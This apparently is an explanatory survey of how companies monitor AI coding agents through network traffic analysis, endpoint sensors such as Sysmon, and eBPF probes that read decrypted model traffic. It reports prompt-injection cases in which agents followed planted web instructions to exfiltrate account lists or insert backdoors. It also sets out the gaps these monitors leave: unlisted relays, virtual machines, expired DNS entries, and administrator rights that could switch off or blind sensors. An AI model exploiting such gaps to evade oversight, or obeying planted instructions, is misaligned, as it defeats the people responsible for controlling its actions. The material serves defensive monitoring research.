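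Microsoft considers its own fix sufficient to remove the practical risk, and the study's results partly support this. In the main experiment, a score of 93.4 percent for the same model corresponded to a projected precision of only 1.5 percent at 20 percent recall, although the classifier's most confident flags were still all correct. The study did not include real users' traffic, where mixed activity and network noise would probably weaken the attack but longer conversations might strengthen it.

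### Recognising the agent or the model

For a company that monitors agents, knowing which agent is running is more useful than knowing what a chat is about. Zhang and colleagues built AgentPrint to identify agents from their traffic. It counts packets and bytes in short slices of time and passes the counts to a neural network. Different tools produce different traffic patterns. Image generation, for instance, appears as a short text, a wait and then a large burst of data.

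AgentPrint identified 50 agents with an F1 score of 0.866, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and 1 is perfect. This was a closed-world test, meaning all the traffic came from agents the system had trained on. With unfamiliar agents mixed in, the median score stayed above 0.80.

However, the conditions were favourable. The researchers wrote prompts that would reliably trigger each agent's special functions, because an agent asked a casual question behaves much like any chatbot. They also assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time and that the observer can pick out the provider's traffic. The study covers online agents, such as the custom versions of ChatGPT, whose tools run on the provider's servers. The result may not carry over to a coding agent on a laptop, where the observer watches traffic between the agent program and its model rather than between a person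 and an agent.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) report the highest accuracy, in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent each of 60 prompts to ten models 100 times, for 60,000 interactions in all, and trained a classifier to identify from the traffic which model had answered. It reached 97.7 percent balanced accuracy, which is the share of each model's interactions it identified correctly, averaged over the ten models. Most of the information was in the bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. In a smaller test, burst features alone gave 94.2 percent, compared with 95.7 percent for all features together.

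The ten models were fairly small open-weight ones that the researchers ran on their own server, although the paper's title mentions cloud services. The classifier only had to choose among models it had been trained on. When the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, accuracy fell from 93.2 to 69.5 percent.

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of two to five agents and tried to infer which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. The best result was 90.7 percent. But a classifier scored only 52 percent when it was trained on teams with a central planner and tested on teams without one, or the reverse, compared with 83 percent when the arrangement stayed the same. This is a bad sign for monitoring, because agent products change often and a classifier trained on last month's version may not recognise this month's.

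### Base rates

All these classifiers worked on traffic in which the thing they looked for was common. On a company network, most connections come from browsers, mail programs and updates. Suppose that 1 connection in 1,000 comes from an agent, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of agent connections and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. For 100,000 connections, the numbers are:

| | From agents | From other software | Total |
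|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are right, or about 8 percent. In general, if p is the share of agent connections, r the share of them that the classifier catches and f the share of other connections that it wrongly flags, the share of correct alerts is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

To make half the alerts correct, the company would have to cut f from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent. It could instead raise p by looking only at connections to known model providers. If 1 in 10 of those comes from an agent, 91 percent of the same classifier's alerts would be correct. This is probably the sensible way to use traffic analysis, but it misses every agent that reaches its model through an unlisted relay.

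Waiting for several alerts from the same laptop is of limited help, because the same false alarms recur. For example, a backup program whose traffic resembles an agent's will resemble it every night it runs.

### Process, user and destination

Even a correct alert can identify only the machine, not the process that sent the traffic. Each packet carries an address and a port number for each end of the connection. The machine's operating system tracks which process is using which port but doesn't put that information in the packet, so only a sensor on that machine can supply it.

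A company can usually use its own records to match an internal IP address to a laptop, and the laptop to whoever logged in. An outside observer often can't do this, because a whole office may share one public address.

The destination can also be unclear. A content-delivery network is a set of servers that answers for many unrelated websites, often from the same addresses. If a model provider uses one, an observer needs the site's name as well as the address to distinguish a model call from a visit to an online shop. Canale and Soulis's detector read names from the laptop's temporary record of recent DNS lookups, so it could tie such a connection to a provider only while the name stayed in that record, which was between one and five minutes. A company that logs lookups at its DNS server can keep them for longer. The log still leaves the destination ambiguous when two names lead to the same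 address, and it omits any lookup that a program encrypts and sends elsewhere.

### The same method against users

A technique that lets an employer recognise agents also lets others watch people. In its announcement, Microsoft warns that governments might look for conversations about protests, banned material, elections or journalism. Zhang and colleagues guessed the occupational categories of 49 volunteers from the agents each preferred to use, reasoning that someone who keeps using a diagnosis agent is probably a doctor. One of their top three guesses was right for 69.1 percent of the volunteers.

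Employers can cause the same harm without meaning to. A company that exempts health services from decryption to protect its staff would undo part of that protection by running a topic classifier on the same traffic. Providers' padding protects users against this, but it also makes legitimate monitoring less accurate, a side effect that providers can't easily avoid.

### What traffic analysis yields on the 90-second run

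Even if the company couldn't decrypt any of the developer's connections, the exchange with the model provider would look like an agent at work. It has 12 rounds in 90 seconds, each an upload followed by a streamed reply. If the agent resends the whole conversation every time, as Codex does, the uploads also keep growing. New requests often follow within a second or two of the last reply, faster than a person could read it and type an answer. An analyst could reasonably conclude that a program is sending the requests, and the handshake fingerprint might narrow down which one.

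Most of the 24 tool calls would appear in the traffic only as pauses. A pause of several seconds could be a test run or the developer approving a command. For connections to the package registry and the code host, the analyst would have only what a proxy records when it passes a connection through without decrypting it.

The upload to the unfamiliar host would stand out by its destination and direction. TLS adds little to the length of the data, so the upload would be roughly the size of the file, unless the tool compressed it first. An analyst could compare that size with the sizes of the files in the project folder and perhaps narrow them to a short list. The timing, in the middle of the agent's run, suggests that the agent was responsible but doesn't rule out the developer.

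If company policy forbids uploads to any unlisted host, the address alone is enough to show a violation. But encrypted traffic isn't enough to show whether an upload violated a policy that depends on what the file contained or whether the developer had asked for the upload.

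## Can endpoint detection tell an AI agent from ordinary software?

Programs start processes, change files and open connections through the operating system, so a sensor on the machine can record which program opened a connection even if the traffic is encrypted. Some companies were already using endpoints this way in 2014. That year, the log-analysis company Splunk published a method for monitoring outbound connections that recorded them on the endpoint with Sysmon, a free Windows tool from Microsoft (Splunk, 2014).

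Endpoint sensors took over much of the proxy's work because they run on the laptop itself and need no root certificate. They work at home as well as in the office, and they can record a connection even when the program rejects the proxy's certificate.

### What the sensor records

An endpoint detection and response (EDR) product sends its sensors' events to a central service for analysis. Sysmon only records events, but it is a good example because Microsoft documents them in detail. According to Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview*, Sysmon is now an optional part of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, and EDR products can use its events. It is off until an administrator enables it.

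Three of its events matter most for an AI agent. Russinovich and Garnier (2024), in *Sysmon v15.15*, describe them as follows:

| Event | When Sysmon writes it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 1, process creation | A program starts | The full command line, the parent process and its command line, and a hash that identifies the program file |
| 3, network connection | A process opens a connection | The process, and the addresses, ports and host names at both ends |
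| 22, DNS query | A process looks up a name | The process and the name, whether or not the lookup succeeds |

Windows reuses its process numbers, so Sysmon gives each process a unique identifier and repeats it in later events. An analyst can use this identifier to join the three records and find, for example, that a program started from a terminal, looked up the code host's name and then connected to the host.

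By default, Sysmon gets the host names in event 3 from a reverse lookup, which asks DNS for the name that belongs to an address. If many websites share the address, the answer is usually the name of the content-delivery network. Event 22 instead records the name that the process itself looked up, even when the answer comes from the laptop's cache. But a program that does its own lookups without using Windows may leave no event 22.

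Sysmon's Event 3, which records network connections, is off by default because it produces so much data, so a company that runs Sysmon with its default settings gets no record of connections. Other events record when a process ends and when a file is created or overwritten. None records ordinary file reads, which are among a coding agent's most common actions.

### From events to a stopped process

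A single event rarely means much. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* describes events as evidence rather than alerts, and advises analysts to read them in sequence. EDR products do this using rules and behavioural models. Rules raise an alert when events match a pattern, such as a document editor starting a shell. Behavioural models score a sequence of events by how closely it resembles known attacks or how far it departs from normal activity, and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold.

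Splunk's *Data Source* page for event 1 lists rules of the first kind, each tied to an attack technique. One detects network traffic during a Python package build, which can mean somebody has tampered with the package. Either a coding agent or a developer working by hand could trigger this rule by installing libraries.

After an alert, most EDR products can end a process, quarantine a file or cut the machine off from the network, either automatically or at an analyst's direction. Ending a process works well against a simple malicious program but is less reliable against an agent. If the response ends only the shell command, the agent may try something else. If it ends the agent program, the agent's loop stops, but commands it has already started can keep running, because Windows doesn't automatically end a process's children. A reliable response therefore has to end the whole process tree,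 though this can't retrieve a file that has already been sent off the machine.

Perez's *Building a Detection Foundation* describes a typical complaint from people who investigate break-ins, that they know PowerShell, a Windows shell, ran but not what it connected to. Sysmon links the program to its connections. For monitoring an agent, it adds three things to what a proxy can record: the program that opened the connection, the program that started it, and local commands that open no connection. It does not add the content of the traffic.

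Security companies developed endpoint detection to find malware. In Sysmon's documentation, Russinovich and Garnier explain many events by the attacks they can reveal, such as one process injecting code into another or a program falsifying a file's creation date. An agent doing ordinary work has little reason to do either. It starts shells, edits source files and connects to well-known companies' servers. Canale and Soulis write that it often does so from inside a legitimate, signed program, such as the process that runs extensions in the code editor VS Code. Checking the signature confirms who published the program but doesn't show what the agent is doing inside it.

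### The behavioural-twin argument

Canale and Soulis argue that no detector can separate agents from other software by behaviour alone. They divide everything a sensor can observe about a program p into two parts:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)).

Here ι is identity, meaning any text that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher, a package name, a host name or an address range. Everything else is behaviour, β. It includes the shape of the process tree, file activity, and the number, timing and volume of connections. The names of general-purpose programs such as python.exe count as behaviour, because they don't show which product is running. The argument then has four steps:

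1. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).
2. A purely behavioural detector f uses only β, so it must give both the same verdict: f(a) = f(b).
3. If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either misses a or wrongly flags b.
4. Such pairs exist. If a script polls a model's API and passes commands to a shell, somebody can point the same script at a package registry and get an ordinary automation script with the same processes and connections.

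The first three steps follow from the definitions, and Canale and Soulis call the result trivial. The fourth is the substantive claim, and they support it with ordinary software that comes close to being a twin. For instance, the command npm install downloads JavaScript packages over TLS and runs their installation scripts in a shell.

The fourth step is convincing for a polling script but less so for a real agent. An agent's next command often follows soon after the model's streamed reply ends, a pattern that a package registry doesn't produce. Canale and Soulis concede that a detector using such timing might separate real agents from real automation, but leave the test to future work. Since they count timing as behaviour, their argument shows only that the process tree and the presence of connections aren't enough to separate the two, not that behaviour can never be enough. A detector based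 on timing might need frequent retraining, like the traffic classifiers of Pouryousef and colleagues.

A chat program and an agent may connect to the same model service, so the connection alone may not tell them apart. Canale and Soulis therefore look for a process that both contacts a model service and starts shells.

### The Agent Detector experiment

They built this idea into Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows. It takes a snapshot every hour instead of recording continuously, so it is not an EDR product. Each scan reads current processes and connections, recent DNS lookups, installed software, configuration files and traces of programs that ran earlier. The program does not read prompts or users' documents, and it never blocks anything.

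The program compares what it finds with a catalog of 39 tools and 184 entries for model services. It recognises a service either by a name in the DNS cache or by an address range that the provider reserves for its API. It classes a process as a "probable agent" if the process communicates with a model and has a shell or interpreter among its children or grandchildren.

To test it, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents without a model. Most contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a fixed, harmless command to a shell that stayed open. This made them easy to detect. It also made exact twins possible, because nothing in the service's reply affected the next command.

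The test also included three AI components that were not agents: a process that loaded a library for running models, an MCP server on its own, and a client that called a model but had no tools. The nine benign workloads were three behavioural twins, five common developer tasks and a loop of version-control commands. The loop had inherited a setting that tells programs where to find an AI service, but it never contacted one.

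The researchers ran the full test on one Windows laptop, five times with a standard user's rights and five times as administrator. In each run, they watched every program for 24 seconds. Agent Detector scanned three times in that period, while the simpler detectors sampled about once a second. The table shows what each detector flagged in most of the five standard-user runs.

| Detector | What it looks for | Agents flagged (of 12) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
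|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature list | Program names of known AI tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | An interpreter with a connection on the usual TLS port and a shell below it | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | Any program with such a connection and a shell below it | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | Model services, known tools and behaviour together | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and npm install. They also missed the agent that used a local model and the one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. On the laptop's everyday software, the broad rule correctly flagged Claude Code but also flagged VS Code and Windows Explorer. The signature list caught none of the synthetic agents because none was a known product.

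Agent Detector caught 10 of the 12 agents in all five standard-user runs and the other two in three runs each. When run as administrator, it caught 11 of the 12 in most runs. It missed the intermittent agent in every administrator run because its scans kept falling at the same point in the agent's regular cycle, not because its access rights were different.

The perfect score depends partly on how the researchers counted. For two of the agents, the only finding was that a process communicated with a model, which was also the finding for the client without tools. If a detection required signs of an agent, the score would be 10 of 12. The researchers also left the three AI components out of the precision figure. Leaving them out is reasonable for a company that wants to find all unapproved AI software. But if the company wants alerts only for agents, those three are false alarms, and precision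 falls from 100 percent to 80 percent (12 of 15).

Canale and Soulis changed the rules after seeing the test results. The first version wrongly flagged the version-control loop. The next missed all four agents whose providers use a shared content-delivery network, because it looked for the wrong kind of entry in the DNS cache. The final version handles all five cases, but because those cases prompted the corrections, they show only that the corrections work. That leaves eight agents and eight benign workloads that didn't prompt a correction.

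The sample is also too small to rank the detectors. The 95 percent confidence interval for precision runs from 74 to 100 percent for Agent Detector and from 39 to 91 percent for the narrow rule, so they overlap. The behavioural rules' precision depends on how many twins the researchers chose to include. The experiment is better evidence of the kinds of mistake each detector makes. Rules that ignore the service's identity wrongly flag twins, whereas Agent Detector fails when it can't identify the service, as when it missed an agent that reached its model through a relay absent from the catalog.

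On the same laptop, Agent Detector agreed with a separate inventory script on all nine real AI tools compared, although the script read similar sources and so wasn't fully independent. Claude Code left six kinds of evidence, including its installed files, settings and session history, while the only evidence of a home-made agent was a connection and a shell.

### What the detector missed because of timing

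In the main test, the scans came within seconds of each agent's start. An hourly scan would rarely come so soon after an agent starts. When Canale and Soulis ran an agent for five seconds and scanned after it had exited, Agent Detector missed it. They also scanned the intermittent agent 40 times at random intervals. It had a connection open at 18 of the scans, and the detector reported it at 15 of the 40, or 38 percent. Only four scans found the connection and a shell together.

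Long-lived connections cause a different problem, because a program doesn't look up the domain name again while the connection stays open. The researchers held six-minute connections to four providers that use shared content-delivery networks. The detector could identify three of them for between two and five minutes, until the DNS entry expired. It could identify OpenAI for 55 seconds in one trial, ten seconds in another and not at all in a third.

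If an agent's provider uses a shared network, an hourly scan would usually fail to identify an agent that holds one connection for hours. Anthropic publishes an address range reserved for its API, so connections to that range stay identifiable for as long as they last. Other providers could help their customers considerably by doing the same.

A continuous sensor would avoid much of this trouble, since Sysmon records a DNS lookup as it happens (event 22) and the record doesn't expire with the cache. Canale and Soulis suggest, but did not test, a rule that flags a process if it looks up a model service's name and then starts a shell. The rule should catch the five-second agent if the service is on the list. But it would probably also flag a code editor that uses a model to complete code while the developer types commands in its built-in terminal. The editor starts that terminal's shell, so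 the events would look much like an agent's.

### Discovery of local agents in commercial products

Microsoft has added discovery of local agents to Defender for Endpoint, its EDR product. The feature is supported only on Windows and works mainly from a list of known products. Microsoft names 23 of them, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Ollama Desktop. Each combination of user, device and agent type counts as one agent, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders appears once.

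For each agent, Microsoft lists the name, version, related process, device, user, dates, any MCP servers it finds, and whether the agent approves actions automatically. The feature does not raise alerts. It requires a Plan 2 licence and Microsoft's own antivirus in active mode, so a company that relies on another antivirus product may not be able to use it. In June, Miller (2026) reported in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that the feature was in preview and expected it to arrive in the second half of the year.

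| | Agent Detector | Defender's local agent discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Known products | 39 tool signatures | 23 named products |
| Home-made agents | Yes, if it can identify the model service during a scan | No method in the published documentation |
| Timing | Hourly scan | When Defender observes the agent's process running |
| What the user is told | A notice that they must acknowledge | Nothing |
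| Blocking | None | Not part of discovery |

A list of agent products suits a company that mainly wants to know who has installed Claude Code. It identifies each agent by name and probably causes few false alarms. But its maintainers have to keep up with new products, and it misses agents that aren't products, such as a short Python script that calls a model. The *AI Agents* page of StepSecurity, which protects developers' machines, describes detection from a similar list.

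A separate Microsoft feature does raise alerts and can block malicious instructions. According to Microsoft, it supports only Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent, and connects to them through hooks, which are points where an agent program lets other software check its actions. This requires support from the agent program, which a sensor recording operating-system events doesn't need.

An endpoint sensor such as Sysmon records many of the commands an AI agent runs, but not the agent's reasoning. Some vendors claim that ordinary endpoint security can't monitor agents at all. In a product announcement reported in Help Net Security's *Operant AI Endpoint Protector secures AI agents and MCP tools*, the security company Operant AI argues that existing tools can't see the level at which agents reason and act. This is fair about reasoning but exaggerated about actions, and Operant has an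 interest in saying it because it sells a replacement.

Canale and Soulis differ from Microsoft on whether to tell users. Their program shows a notice whenever it finds an unapproved agent, because they think most people who use one mean no harm and may not know the policy. They also fear that blocking agents would push them onto personal devices, where the company can't find them. The notice also addresses a privacy problem, since the program's hourly findings together show when each employee works with an agent. A company could reasonably follow their recommendation to start without notices while it measures false alarms, but only after telling staff in general terms that it monitors for agents.

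### Where an endpoint sensor does not reach

**Cloud-hosted agents.** An agent that runs on its vendor's servers starts no processes on the laptop, so the laptop's sensor can record at most the browser or other program the developer used to start it. The vendor or the cloud platform has to supply any further record. Microsoft lists cloud agents in the same inventory as local ones, but only those from supported platforms.

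A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The laptop's sensor can record that the virtual machine is running, but not the processes inside it. In the Agent Detector experiment, every detector missed an agent inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine. Containers on a Windows laptop often run inside a virtual machine too. Containers on a Linux server usually share the server's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a sensor on the server can record their processes. Companies can put a sensor inside a virtual machine, such as the Linux version of Sysmon, but they have to install it in each one and collect its events.

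Personal laptops and other unmanaged devices have no company sensor. If a developer runs an agent on one, the company has to rely on the services the agent contacts, such as the code host.

**Gaps on a managed laptop.** Even a running sensor doesn't record every tool call. A file edit or web request that the agent program carries out itself starts no new process, and a web search run on the model provider's servers leaves no separate trace on the laptop. Sysmon runs as a protected service, so an agent with an ordinary user's rights can't easily interfere with it, but an administrator can switch it off. Developers often have administrator rights, and an agent may be able to use them. Companies can reduce this risk by limiting those rights, sending events to a separate server as they occur and investigating any laptop that stops reporting.

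### What the sensor would record of the 90-second run

Suppose the developer's laptop runs Windows and the company has enabled all the Sysmon events described above. The agent program runs as a separate process and starts a new shell for each command.

| What the agent does | What Sysmon records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the model 12 times | The lookup of the provider's name and the agent program's connection | The prompts and replies, and often the number of calls |
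| Runs the tests | The shell and the test program, with their command lines | The test results |
| Reads the test and the source | Usually nothing | Which files the agent read |
| Downloads a library | The package manager, its connection to the registry and the new files | Whether the library is safe |
| Edits a source file | The file's name, if the agent program overwrites the file | The change itself |
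| Uses the code host | The version-control program and its connection | The developer's token and the code exchanged |
| Sends a file to an unfamiliar host | The command, the name lookup and the connection | The file's contents and the amount of data sent |

Sysmon would give less information about the model calls than traffic analysis would. If the agent program keeps one connection open for all 12 calls, Sysmon may log only one network connection event (event 3).

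Event 1 would give much more detail about the upload, because it contains the full command line, which would probably include the file's name and the destination. The upload process's parent is a shell, and that shell's parent is the agent program, so an analyst could attribute the upload to the agent with some confidence, even though the process ran under the developer's account. This would be harder if the agent were an extension inside VS Code, because the editor might be an ancestor of both the agent's shells and the developer's own.

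What Sysmon records also depends on how the agent uses its shell. If the agent keeps one shell open and uploads a file with a command built into that shell, no new process starts, so Sysmon logs no new event 1. It would still record the lookup and the connection under the shell's name, but not which file the shell sent. Windows can log PowerShell commands separately, and Perez treats that log as a necessary addition to Sysmon.

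These events might not raise an alert. Developers send files to new hosts for ordinary reasons, and a rule written for malware might ignore a well-known command-line tool. A company could write its own rule that flags connections to unlisted hosts by any process descended from a known agent. This rule wouldn't flag the developer's own uploads, whereas a proxy rule based only on the destination can't distinguish them from the agent's. But the company would need a sensor that records the parent of every process and a reliable way to recognise the agent program.

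## Can the endpoint recover what the encryption hides?

TLS protects data only while it travels between two programs. A program writes its request in readable form and hands it to a TLS library, which encrypts it. The same library decrypts the replies. A sensor that copies the data just before encryption and just after decryption can read an agent's exchange with its model without a substitute certificate.

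Monitoring at the endpoint doesn't change the connection. The agent program still checks the real server's certificate, so certificate pinning, client certificates and Encrypted Client Hello don't interfere with monitoring the way they do with an interception proxy.

### Reading inside the machine with eBPF

On Linux, sensors of this kind use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. *ClawLess* (2026), a security design for agents, uses eBPF because it requires no change to the kernel's source code and no extra kernel module. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent-Warden* how eBPF works. An administrator attaches a program to a hook, a point in the system's code, and the kernel runs the program whenever execution reaches that point. Before the kernel loads a program, its verifier rejects the program unless it can show that the program will finish in bounded time and use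 memory safely.

A probe is an eBPF program attached in this way. It can sit on a kernel function, such as the one that opens a file, or on a function in an ordinary library. A model call would pass through the probes as follows:

1. The agent program passes its readable request to the TLS library's write function, which is SSL_write in the widely used OpenSSL library.
2. A probe on that function copies the request and notes the process that made it.
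3. The library encrypts the request and sends it as usual.
4. When the reply arrives, the library decrypts it and returns it through its read function, SSL_read, where another probe copies it.
5. A monitoring program outside the kernel collects the copies and puts the streamed pieces back together.

The verifier limits each program to 512 bytes of working memory, so the probes in *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) search for a few telltale words near the start of each message and leave the rest of the work to software outside the kernel.

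### The semantic gap

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the semantic gap between an agent's purpose and its recorded actions with the example of an agent that is supposed to tidy up some code. While looking up documentation, the agent reads a planted instruction on a web page and inserts a backdoor. The agent's own software logs a successful call to run a script, and a system sensor records a shell writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither shows that the agent's purpose had changed.

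Ordinary endpoint events, such as those from Sysmon, record only what an agent did, while decrypted model traffic mainly shows why. To link actions to their purpose, a monitor needs both records and a way to tell which model reply led to which events.

### How AgentSight links replies to actions

AgentSight, an open-source tool, collects an agent's messages and its system activity separately. Probes on the TLS library's read and write functions capture the prompts and replies, while kernel probes capture process starts, file openings and network connections. To limit the volume of data, AgentSight follows the agent's process tree inside the kernel and passes on only events from the agent and its descendants.

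It then uses three signals to link a reply to the events that follow it:

- **Ancestry.** The process descends from the agent program.
- **Time.** The event falls within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply.
- **Matching arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

A second language model reads the joined trace. AgentSight prompts it to act as a security analyst, and it returns a written assessment with a confidence score. Zheng and colleagues added this step because fixed rules can't cover every way an agent might stray from its task.

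The 90-second run shows what the joined trace adds, assuming the developer's laptop runs Linux and the probes recognise the agent's TLS library.

| Seconds | Decrypted model traffic | Kernel events | Main link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | The developer's request; replies asking for a test run and two files | A shell and the test program start; the agent opens the files | Ancestry, file names |
| 14–38 | Replies asking for a newer library | The package manager starts, connects to the registry and writes files | Ancestry, library name |
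| 38–58 | Replies asking for recent code changes | The version-control program connects to the code host | Ancestry, command |
| 58–70 | A reply containing the edit | The agent program opens the source file for writing | File name |
| 70–74 | A reply asking for a command that sends a project file to an unfamiliar host | A shell starts an upload tool, which opens the file and connects | All three |
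| 74–90 | Replies asking for a last test run and a save; the final message | The test program runs; the version-control program connects | Ancestry, command |

The monitor can answer more of its four questions from the row for seconds 70 to 74 than from any record discussed so far. That row links the upload to the agent, identifies the file and the host, and shows that the command came from the model. The requests just before it contain everything the model had read by then, including any planted instruction the agent read in the downloaded library and any earlier message in which the developer mentioned the host.

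A reviewer would still have to infer the reason for the upload. A planted instruction in the conversation is strong evidence of the cause, but the model's own reasoning may remain unreadable, as it does at a proxy.

### Overhead and case studies

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. Bao and colleagues later timed AgentSight and their own tool, AgentLoupe, on similar tasks, with five runs each.

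| Extra running time | AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to know a code project | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Mean | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The two means for AgentSight agree, which is encouraging, but the figures for single tasks are rough. The 4.9 percent comes from a difference of 1.1 seconds, and an agent may take a different number of steps each time it does the same task. In the test by Bao and colleagues, compiling ran very slightly faster with one stripped-down version of AgentLoupe than with no monitoring, which can only be noise. The AgentSight figures also leave out the second model, which runs separately and doesn't delay the agent but does cost money to run.

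Zheng and colleagues describe three cases in which AgentSight found real problems. In the first, an agent had to download and build a software project whose introductory file pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal. In the second case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents worked on one project. The trace, which had 3,153 events after merging, showed them waiting for each other and competing for locked files.

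These cases show that the method can work, but they don't establish how often it does, because Zheng and colleagues chose situations with a problem to find and give no false-positive rate. In the attack case, a second model that flagged every trace would have done just as well.

### Tests that include harmless runs

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the error rates that the case studies lack, although for different software. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions in containers, some with a planted attack, and kept the kernel events, the agent's transcript and its tool descriptions for each. They used an older tracing tool instead of eBPF and took the conversation from the agent's own log instead of the TLS library, so the experiment tests the value of combining kernel events with the agent's conversation, not AgentSight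 itself.

Combining the transcript with kernel events generally improved detection. All ten detectors did best with both records when tested on the kinds of attack they had trained on, and seven did with unfamiliar kinds. The two records also miss different attacks. A tampered tool that quietly copies credentials into a log file leaves almost no sign in the transcript but does show up in the kernel events. When planted text merely changes what the agent tells its user, the transcript contains much more evidence than the kernel events.

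King and colleagues also compared detectors on 1,871 sessions that used MCP tools, with 731 confirmed attacks among them.

| Detector | What it reads | Attacks caught | Other sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP scanner | Tool descriptions | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, a general language model shown 14 example sessions | Both records | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| XGBoost, a statistical classifier trained on such sessions | Both records | 92.2% | 3.8% |
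| Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model trained on such sessions | Kernel events only | 98.1% | 2.6% |

Qwen3-80B is the closest match to AgentSight's second model, because it judges a written record without special training. If 1 session in 1,000 contained an attack, then out of 100,000 sessions the model would catch 73 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 7,300 harmless sessions, so only 1 percent of its alerts would be correct. A stricter threshold wouldn't fix this, because the model gives many sessions the same confidence score. With any threshold that keeps the false alarm rate to 5 percent or less, it catches only 0.7 percent of attacks.

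King and colleagues measured the effect of the examples with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). Giving Qwen3-80B 14 examples raised its AUROC on both records together from 0.63 to 0.84. A stronger model might well need less help, but a company that relies on one should measure its error rate on its own agents' ordinary work.

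The trained detectors look much better, but they were tested on the kinds of attack they had been trained on. On unfamiliar kinds, XGBoost's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.85, while Llama-3.1-8B still scored 0.92. Llama's score dropped to 0.76 when the researchers retrained and tested it on records with most network addresses and temporary file names masked. Some of its success probably came from recognising the laboratory's stand-in addresses, which a real attacker wouldn't use.

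Ordinary rules for kernel events did worst. The default rules of Falco, a common open-source rule engine for Linux servers, flagged every session because the agent's normal behaviour triggers them. The median attack session and the median harmless session each started seven programs.

Some designs would act on the comparison automatically. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes intervening when an agent's reasoning doesn't match its recorded behaviour. *AgentKernel* (2026) would assess the agent's intent before a tool starts, then use eBPF to restrict the tool to a list of permitted operations. Unlike a report written afterwards, blocking could stop the two-second upload. But at error rates like those of Qwen3-80B, it would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

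### Where the links break

Each of the three signals that Zheng and colleagues use fails in ordinary situations, so their claim that the signals together definitively establish cause and effect is too strong.

A detector that relies on process ancestry can attribute a process to the wrong agent. Canale and Soulis had a coding agent run their tests, and their detector at first attributed an MCP server from one test to that coding agent. The coding agent was an ancestor of the server, but not the relevant one. The same could happen with agents that start subagents.

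The time window works for commands that start immediately. If the developer takes ten seconds to approve a command, it starts long after the window has closed and has to be linked to the reply by its process ancestry and arguments. When several agents are running, one agent's command may also fall into the window after another agent's reply.

Argument matching requires a command's text to stay the same between the model's reply and the operating system, but a shell may change the command before running it, for instance by filling in a variable. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows and classes 11,982 of them, about a quarter, as exposed to changes along the way, though not all of these change. A test run also starts programs that the model never mentioned, which argument matching can't link to the model's reply at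 all.

Delayed effects are a more serious problem. If an agent schedules an hourly job, the system's scheduler starts it, so the job doesn't descend from the agent and runs far too late to fall within the time window. AgentSight therefore can't link the job to the reply that led to it. AgentLoupe addresses this by attaching a label to each model exchange. The processes that the exchange sets off inherit the label, as do the files they write and any program that later opens those files. In separate tests, Bao and colleagues traced a harmful scheduled job to the model exchange that had created it, and a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had left in a file.

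Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues, tracks files in a similar way and added 0.2 to 3.5 percent to running time. It doesn't read prompts, so it can link a later event to an agent but not to a particular reply. Its file labels also disappear when the machine restarts.

Labels cause the opposite error by creating too many links. If the agent edits a source file and the developer compiles the project an hour later, the compiler reads the file and takes on the agent's label. The link is real, but a reviewer could easily mistake the developer's work for the agent's. Bao and colleagues acknowledge they haven't measured how often their labels spread too far or not far enough.

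### Is the observation point tamper-proof?

Zheng and colleagues argue that an agent can't avoid the kernel or the network, which they call "tamper-proof boundaries". The argument works best for actions, because an agent can leave something out of its own log but can't start a program without the kernel. With AgentSight, the agent also keeps running under the user's ordinary account and only the probes have administrator rights, so the agent can't simply switch the probes off.

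The protection no longer holds once the agent gains administrator rights. Cui and colleagues say that they trust the kernel, eBPF and the program that loads the probes, and that eBPF's checks are not an absolute security boundary. *ClawGuard* (2026) points out that somebody who controls the kernel can blind eBPF sensors and forge their records, so it monitors the machine's electromagnetic emissions from outside. *ClawLess* assumes that agents can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism. Trusting the kernel seems reasonable when a coding agent runs under a restricted account, but much less so on laptops where developers, and therefore their agents, have administrator rights.

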